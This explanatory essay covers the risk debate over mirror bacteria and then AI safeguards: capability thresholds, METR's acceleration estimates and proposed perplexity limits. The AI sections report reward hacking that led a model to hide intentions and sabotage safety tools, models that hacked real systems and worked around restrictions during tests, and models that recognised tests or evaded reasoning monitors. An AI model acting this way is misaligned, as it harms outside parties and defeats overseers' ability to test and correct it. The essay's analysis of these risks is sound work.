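Mirror life once looked like a safety measure. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed it in their book *Regenesis* as a contained system that would not interact with other life. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the synthetic biologist John Glass says in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). The foundation paid for early work, and Chinese and German funders also supported mirror biology.

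Chemists at Purdue University briefly warned in the 1990s that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life, but nobody followed up on the warning. Glass recalls that the 2019 meeting included no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist. Chemists also did not know how far biologists had got with synthetic cells, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become.

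Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began looking into the danger of mirror bacteria with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists to find a flaw in his reasoning, and none could. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

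The immunologist Timothy Hand was unworried at first, because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered that antibody production usually starts only after other immune cells have detected an invader, using receptors that depend on handedness. Glass said he started "feeling ill" as he realised where twenty years of his own work might lead. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared a 2019 grant for mirror-cell research, became first author of the *Science* article.

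Unlike most of the physicists who reviewed the colliders, Adamala and Glass reached a conclusion that went against their professional interest.

### The evidence for each step

Nobody has studied a mirror bacterium, so the case for danger combines experiments on related things with inference and analogy.

| Step in the argument | Main support | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It could feed itself | Ordinary *E. coli* can live on nutrients without handedness, such as glycerol | Experiment on ordinary bacteria, then inference |
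| Viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it | The cell could not read their genes | Inference from well-established chemistry |
| Predators would kill less of it | They might not detect or digest it | Inference, with little data |
| Immune systems would mostly miss it | Mirror proteins provoke weak antibody responses or none | Experiment on molecules, then inference |
| Infections could be deadly | Inherited immune defects are often fatal | Analogy |
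| It could spread around the world | Invasive species spread when they have few enemies | Analogy |
| Nobody could reverse a release | No treatment could reach every ecosystem | Inference |

The most certain step in the argument is that mirror bacteria would be immune to viruses. Jack Szostak, one of the Nobel laureates, told Harvard Magazine he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" of it (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025). Viruses are the most common cause of death for bacteria, so this immunity would be a large advantage.

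Whether that advantage would outweigh a poor diet is much less certain. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". They could not easily use most of the sugars around them. Cooper and Sweere agree that this would slow the bacteria's growth, but reply that a population grows whenever births exceed deaths.

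Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond add 10% a day by dividing and lose 10% a day, so that their number stays level. Mirror bacteria might add only 5%. If they lost just 1%, because viruses and predators left them alone, they would grow by

5% − 1% = 4% a day,

enough to multiply more than a millionfold in a year if nothing else held them back. If they lost 6%, they would shrink by 1% a day and 97% of them would be gone within a year. The outcome depends on the death rate, which nobody has measured.

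Predators of bacteria matter here, and biologists know little about them. According to slides from a workshop at the National Academies in Washington, many of the single-celled creatures that eat bacteria are indiscriminate and may not rely on handedness to catch them. According to the technical report, quoted in the same slides, nobody has described these feeding mechanisms well in any organism. Cooper and Sweere expect that a predator could swallow a mirror bacterium but not digest it.

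Some experiments have tested how the immune system responds to mirror proteins. Mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that immune cells display to one another to start a full response. Stamper (2026), in *Adaptive immune responses to mirror antigens*, found that published studies mostly report weak antibody responses or none. Many of these studies are old, though, and ordinary amino acids may have contaminated their samples. A whole bacterium also carries fats and other molecules that a purified protein lacks.

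Some immune defences should still work against mirror bacteria. Macrophages, a type of immune cell, can swallow latex beads and asbestos without recognising them, and the corrosive chemicals they use to kill microbes do not depend on molecular handedness. These defences might partly make up for the ones that fail if the two operate side by side, but if they operate in sequence, one failure could disable the whole chain.

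Cooper and Sweere judge how bad that would be by looking at people born with a single broken part of the immune system. Two such disorders kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably get past more defences than either disorder removes. But the comparison is imperfect because those patients fall ill from germs that have evolved to infect people, and a mirror germ's tools for invading tissue would probably fail. It would have to enter through the small breaks in skin and gut that ordinary bacteria routinely pass through, then do harm just by multiplying.

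The argument can still hold if some of its steps are wrong. Adamala and colleagues think that even a mirror bacterium with few hosts and habitats could do unprecedented and irreversible harm. The claim that mirror bacteria might threaten most complex life requires nearly every step to be right, and it relies most heavily on the analogies.

### Why they rejected containment

Biologists in the 1970s weakened their bacteria so that they would die outside the laboratory. Researchers could similarly make mirror bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, and several such dependencies would make an accidental escape very unlikely to cause harm. Adamala and colleagues reject this approach because evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard, and because once a weakened version existed, somebody else could make one without the weakness and release it deliberately.

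Sealed laboratories have the same limits. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of roughly 70 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human actions exposed people to high-risk germs. Most were accidents and a few were deliberate. Other incidents probably went unreported. Doctors can usually control the consequences of a rare escape by an ordinary germ, but a mirror bacterium that established itself might never be eradicated.

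A few existing antibiotics should still work against mirror bacteria, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. But antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to help clear an infection, and no one could treat every wild plant and animal. The technical report also considers releasing mirror viruses to kill the bacteria, but gives them "little realistic prospect" of averting large and irreversible harm, in a passage Micah Hanks quotes in the online magazine The Debrief.

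### The recommendation and the response

Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, even contained ones, "unless compelling evidence emerges" that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They wanted funders to refuse such work and governments to consider controls on a few of the technologies that lead towards it. They did not ask for new limits on mirror molecules for medicine or on most research into synthetic cells.

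Other bodies took up the recommendation quickly:

- Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis independently in 2025 and supported its main findings, according to Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*.
- UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells.
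- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charities said they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe.
- The World Health Organization concluded in February 2026 that mirror life offered few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition (WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026)).
- The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for "red lines" and suggested a dedicated global forum.

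Most of this is advice. In the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the bioethicist Alta Charo pointed out that nobody can enforce UNESCO's moratorium. The online discussion page *Mirror Biology Research* (Society Speaks, 2026) quotes an August 2026 paper from the research organisation RAND on "the absence of a concerted effort to govern" the field. In November, RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra and colleagues, 2026) still described policy discussions as "emerging".

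### Too early, overstated, or too broad?

Ellington compared the warning to "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime 30 years down the road". RAND's guide puts mirror life 10 to 30 years away. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, says that mirror life is far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature.

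Cuéllar and colleagues see the best reason to act in the fact that mirror bacteria are still a long way off. Diplomats began trying to control nuclear weapons after the United States had used them, and by then several governments wanted their own. In 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to make mirror bacteria, so nobody would have to give anything up under a ban. They also warn that AI and an investment of $500 million to $1 billion could make mirror bacteria possible sooner. Glass worries that a drug company might later promise that its mirror organism was safely contained (Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*).

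Other critics think the warning gives an "inflated view of the danger", Ornes reports. Some researchers add that certain sugars on ordinary germs already occur in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system recognises both. These objections weaken the claim that immune defences would fail completely, but they do not show that the remaining defences would be enough. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), the scientists behind the warning had themselves suggested that some natural antimicrobial molecules, and one branch of a group of blood proteins that attack microbes, might still respond.

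Several people on both sides accept that nobody can quantify the risk. Michael Kay, one of the 38, said there was too little information for a definitive estimate (IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*). Ellington ranks mirror life at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, but wants more study because so much is unknown.

At a 2026 panel in Geneva, speakers noted that mainstream public agencies had funded the early science, while charities concerned with human extinction had backed much of the warning effort (GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026)). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which several of the 38 scientists founded. That fund asked for the National Academies workshop, sponsored the session where Stamper spoke and employs Sweere. These ties do not make the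 biology wrong, but they make the supporting papers less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number, so the German review matters more.

The most practical disagreement is over where research should stop. Adamala and others would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because they think it would make a living mirror cell much easier to build. Zhu wants mirror ribosomes because they might make medicines more efficiently than chemists can. Ellington has doubts about the danger, but he suggested at the workshop that the ribosome might be a red line.

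Charo warned that badly worded bans prohibit research they were not meant to cover. Laws against human cloning in the 1990s often covered laboratory work that had nothing to do with making babies. She also criticised moratoria with no stated end. In 2015 the organisers of a summit on gene editing called for a halt until there was an undefined "societal consensus", which she regards as a prohibition in disguise. The phrase "compelling evidence" has the same weakness, since nobody has said what evidence would be enough.

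### Abstaining from something nobody has built

The case against making mirror bacteria is still strong, mainly because little would be lost by not making them. Their clearest use would be to produce mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, concluded that the risks "currently far outweigh the benefits". Mirror bacteria therefore come close to meeting Stephen Gardiner's condition that people care little about the gains they give up. Mirror ribosomes do not, so the dispute over them requires an estimate of risks and benefits.

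NASA ended the Apollo quarantine after testing lunar samples, and American officials relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA as evidence about the modified bacteria accumulated. But a successful ban on mirror bacteria would permanently prevent direct tests of the danger. If nobody ever builds mirror bacteria, they will cause no disaster, whether or not the danger is real. Someone who now thinks there is a 10% chance that it is real should therefore still think so after a century without a disaster, unless other evidence arrives.

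Researchers can safely gather some evidence about mirror bacteria by testing ordinary ones. A mirror-image antibiotic should affect an ordinary bacterium as the ordinary antibiotic would affect a mirror one. *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* used this approach and found that the mirror versions of several antibiotics were largely ineffective. Its reviewers called the experiment a reasonable proxy but said that the conclusion about mirror bacteria "remains an inference". Biologists could similarly feed ordinary bacteria mirror nutrients to estimate how poorly a mirror bacterium would grow in the wild. Poor growth in many such tests would support Ellington and might eventually justify relaxing the ban on some precursor research.

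Abstention also has to last. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone broke the ban and succeeded, the chance of it happening within 50 years would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%.

Adamala and colleagues therefore suggested research on detection and treatment in case prevention fails, provided nobody builds mirror bacteria to do it. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* explores one way of detecting such bacteria with light.

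## Advanced AI: safeguards set before the worst harms

Because nobody seemed to be building mirror bacteria, scientists could ask the world not to start. But companies are already building and selling advanced AI, so any safeguards have to be set while that work continues. AI models have also caused some harm, though nothing close to the disasters people fear most.

### What AI models have done

In training, a program often scores a model's work, and the model sometimes learns to raise its score by fooling the program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic published an experiment on this in November 2025. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to. The researchers had given it information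 about ways to cheat, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

In July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that several of the company's models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, an unreleased research model attacked outside systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

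The false information only partly excuses the models' behaviour. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. The company called the behaviour misaligned, but narrow because the models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done.

Anthropic described more cases that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Fortune reported that one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

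No AI system has permanently escaped human control, and none has come close to causing human extinction. In early 2026, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A rogue deployment that people could still find and shut down would be far from a lasting loss of control.

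Researchers at Anthropic collect small misdeeds by AI models, such as altered records and hidden code changes, as "concrete anchor points" for otherwise abstract threats. Developers can measure such failures and build safeguards against them. It is less clear whether they are near misses, as the eroded seals on the Space Shuttle were. That depends on whether the same fault in a much more capable model would end in disaster, and people disagree about that.

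### From a test to a safeguard

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards. The developer starts from a feared harm, such as an untrained person making a biological weapon, and works out what ability in a model would make that harm much more likely. It then tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, or if the testers cannot rule it out, the stronger safeguards apply.

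When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had passed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it applied the matching safeguards. The safeguards made the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal and limited its answers on a narrow set of weapons-related topics. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical.

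Thresholds let a developer act without estimating the probability of a disaster, since it only has to find out what a model can do. But the developer still has to judge how much ability is dangerous, and it also runs the tests and can rewrite the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to hold back its own development if its safeguards were not ready. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* accepts the company's reasoning that stopping alone would put it at a disadvantage while rivals carry on, and finds this more worrying than bad faith would have been.

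### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly show signs of knowing when someone is testing them. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report released with the model, OpenAI reported more such signs (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

This weakens the evidence from any test the model passes. Suppose a model behaves safely in all of 3,000 tests. By the rule of three, its rate of dangerous behaviour is below 0.1%. If it recognised 2,700 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper bound rises to

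3 ÷ 300 = 1%.

If the model recognised every test, the tests provide no bound. Nobody can be sure which of these cases applies, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The break-ins reported in July involved the opposite mistake, since the models had been told that real systems were part of a simulation. A model that has learned to expect tests might do real damage, believing that nothing is at stake. More realistic tests would help with the first problem but would also make it harder for a model to tell real situations from simulated ones.

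### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

AI models now do part of the work of building better models. If this speeds up progress enough, models could become far more capable before anyone has worked out how to control them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways of meeting it:

- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
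- Anthropic could "observe or expect" its models to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The company's position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026, while it was preparing to go public. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

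The next day Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company had now decided that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. This is compatible with the system card, which assessed a single model.

A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores measure finished models, so by the time they show faster progress, the research behind them is months old. A company that waited for clear evidence would set safeguards for a stage it had already passed. Anthropic had admitted to missing one acceleration.

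Outsiders, however, cannot check an expectation. Zinner points out that the filing omits the names of the future models, the amount of acceleration the company expects, and any date. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a daily news briefing, repeats TechCrunch's caution that a prospectus is both disclosure and marketing. A company whose product speeds up its own improvement might well attract investors. But American law lets investors sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives a company some reason to be careful.

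Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy's main response is a plan called "eyes on everything", under which the company would record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. The company also plans more research on security, systematic checks of whether its models are behaving as intended, and risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

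The company also has a strong interest in the acceleration it is watching for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that using AI to improve AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, but it was at least a public body that answered to Congress.

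### METR's estimate and the missing evidence

METR had published its own findings five days before the decision. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment from the company. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

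The estimate depends a good deal on how one does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
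| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Range that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Either way, well-defined tasks are the easiest to measure, and progress on less defined work could be slower.

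METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast, that makes the speed with AI's contribution alone

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times

the old one. This falls short of two, but the policy asks only that AI account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's guess would satisfy that condition, if it is right.

Readers cannot easily tell whether it is right. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere is part of the hazard. The two companies that found weaknesses in encryption in December 2026 also withheld their methods. But secrecy makes errors in an argument harder to catch. Outsiders found the gaps in Brookhaven's argument about the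 Moon only because the physicists had published it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report from Anthropic.

An earlier document shows how much redaction can matter. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations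 leaned towards thinking it had not.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how fast people work. Progress comes from more computing and from better methods, and AI researchers directly improve only the methods. If each used to supply half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

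0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times as much at the start of the acceleration and perhaps 10 now, because people find the easiest ideas first.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This fits well but is weak support, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had made this point in May when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

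### The delay announced in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company was slowing one part of its work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as a follow-up to a September essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development.

News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to improve security. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describes a delay in training. But Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes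 a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so a pause in release alone would do little about the hazard the threshold was meant to address.

Progress is now twice as fast, so six weeks brings about as much as three months did before, and the delay is a real setback. It is still much shorter than the seven-month moratorium on recombinant DNA, which covered the whole field. Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose on the news, when it faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety.

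### A proposed limit on all developers

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

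Such limits need a common yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability for each possible next word. If it gave the words that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and two companies can compare results if they use the same text and adjust for how their models divide it up.

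Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He warned that limiting perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

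That last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable. Models also learn to game their scores in this kind of training, so the limit could encourage one of the faults it was meant to guard against. Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far a model is from human ability. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models of the time.

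Shared limits address the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for not adopting stricter measures on its own. Companies could base these limits on a set of tests instead of a single number such as perplexity, but they would still need someone to check the results and decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported that he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger judged current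 models to be low-risk, so his estimate concerns systems that do not exist yet.

A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives. That probability is a million times higher than the ceiling of one in ten million that Huw Price suggested for AI. Both probabilities rest on expert judgement.

Some forecasters have brought their dates forward. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in 2027 a company would probably have AI good enough to replace its human researchers entirely, unless developers deliberately slowed down. People who accept this forecast about ability can still disagree about whether such systems would be dangerous.

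Sceptics give much lower figures. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity below 0.01%. That is at least a thousand times lower than Hubinger's estimate, a gap about as wide as the one between NASA's engineers and managers over the Shuttle's risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with strong records in general forecasting gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, while AI specialists gave 3%. But the general forecasters underestimated AI's progress, giving it only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

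Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probability estimates for the worst AI harms are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have neither similar past events nor an established theory to work from. This objection applies equally to low and high estimates, and it leaves governments to decide without a probability.

### Laws about harms that nobody has seen

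In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to guard against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and be able to shut their models down. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from the state, objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical dangers to human existence and neglected harms that AI was known to cause, such as discrimination and faked images. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do, but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

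A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. These risks include a model evading its developer's control and contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The law therefore covers a harm that has not occurred, but it lets companies choose their own safeguards. A company can change its plan if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change.

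The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had broken out of test environments and into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so does not cover testing before release, which is when Anthropic's models broke into real systems.

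## Which methods carry over to AI

Each method of justifying a safeguard, or of going ahead without one, depended on facts specific to its case. The air around a bomb followed known physical laws, cosmic rays had struck the Moon for billions of years, and bacteria behaved the same whether or not anyone was testing them. Advanced AI meets few of these conditions.

### Calculating what a system could do

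The bomb physicists compared how fast fusion could supply energy with how fast hot air would lose it, so they didn't have to predict exactly how burning air would behave. Nobody has found a quantity that allows a similar comparison for AI. Electricity and chips limit how much a model can compute, but the harm it could do does not depend on how much energy it uses. For example, writing a message that tricks someone into revealing a password takes about as much electricity as writing a recipe.

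Software engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will never do a specified thing. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (2026) explains that proof can succeed where testing cannot, because no number of good runs shows that a program is safe, though one bad run shows that it is unsafe. The proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it and the mathematical theory behind it. Someone also has to define "safe" exactly, which is much easier for a program that manages a computer's memory than for a model that answers any question in English. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sets the goal of numerical assurances like those for jet engines and reactors, but says that current methods cannot give strong ones for the most advanced systems.

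Statistical guarantees exist for much narrower questions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to calculate a guaranteed lower bound on the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous, but showing that it is safe enough would require an upper bound covering every prompt anyone might type.

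The closest thing to the bomb physicists' argument is an argument about a kind of AI that nobody has yet built. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training would reward it for fitting a fixed set of data, and never for what happened after people acted on its answers. A separate check would withhold any answer that the system predicted would raise the risk of harm too much. A disaster would therefore require the system to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a system that does this.

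Suppose a disaster required 20 of these errors and each had a 1-in-10 chance. If they were independent, the chance of all 20 would be

0.1²⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

If a single hidden goal could cause all the failures, the chance of them happening together would be roughly the chance that the system acquires that goal, which might be far higher. The training rule is meant to prevent this kind of common-cause failure, since a system that never gains from the consequences of its answers has no obvious reason to acquire such a goal.

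The proof does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. It also measures danger by what the available data would lead one to expect, so its bound leaves out any hazard missing from the data, much as the calculations for Castle Bravo left out lithium-7's reaction. The proof supports building a different kind of system from today's leading models, and it does not apply to those models because companies train them partly by rewarding the effects of their answers.

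### Looking for AI's cosmic rays

Comparison with nature requires similar events that have already happened many times, and human minds are one candidate. More than 100 billion people have lived, and none has taken permanent control of the world. By the rule of three, the chance per person is below about 3 in 100 billion. But people, unlike AI systems, die and cannot copy themselves. AI Impacts quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that intelligent machines would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He expected them to take control at some stage.

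The comparison looks worse between species, because humans became more capable than other animals and now decide whether many of them survive. A single case is weak evidence, but this is the closest natural precedent for a more capable kind of mind.

Companies are another candidate. They can do things no individual could, they sometimes profit at other people's expense, and societies have survived many of them. But a company acts through employees who can refuse, resign or talk to journalists. An AI system that did the work itself would remove most of those checks.

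Earlier AI models are the best match because people have used them billions of times without a catastrophe. Their record has the same weakness that Brookhaven's physicists found in the evidence from the Moon, where the events most like the new experiment were the rarest. People worry about a new model because of abilities that older ones lacked, and the older models' record provides the least evidence about those abilities.

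Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on experience. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a system has to perform reliably in minor jobs before anyone gives it important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of anything important. This argument is convincing for systems whose faults appear early, but less so for a system that behaves well until it has more power. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that AI can also help to detect.

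### Containing something that can look for a way out

A lunar microbe could have escaped only through a gap it happened to reach, whereas a capable AI system could search for one. This undermines the arithmetic used for Mars samples, which multiplies the failure rates of several barriers, because once an attacker has found a flaw in a barrier, that barrier fails every time. Testers would have to try each barrier against an opponent at least as skilled as the system inside. Cryptographers test new codes in roughly this way, but a better attacker can still weaken one later, as an AI model did in 2026 to the signature method HAWK.

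AI is also built to be used. A company earns nothing from a model it keeps isolated from users, while NASA could keep its rocks sealed and lose little but time. Every answer a model gives a user leaves containment, and many customers want models that can run code and use the internet.

A second program could inspect whatever the model tries to do. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues from the theory of computation that no such program could be right about every possible AI. Adding a harmful instruction to the end of a harmless program creates a program that causes harm if, and only if, the original finishes. A checker that could always predict harm could therefore tell whether any harmless program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case.

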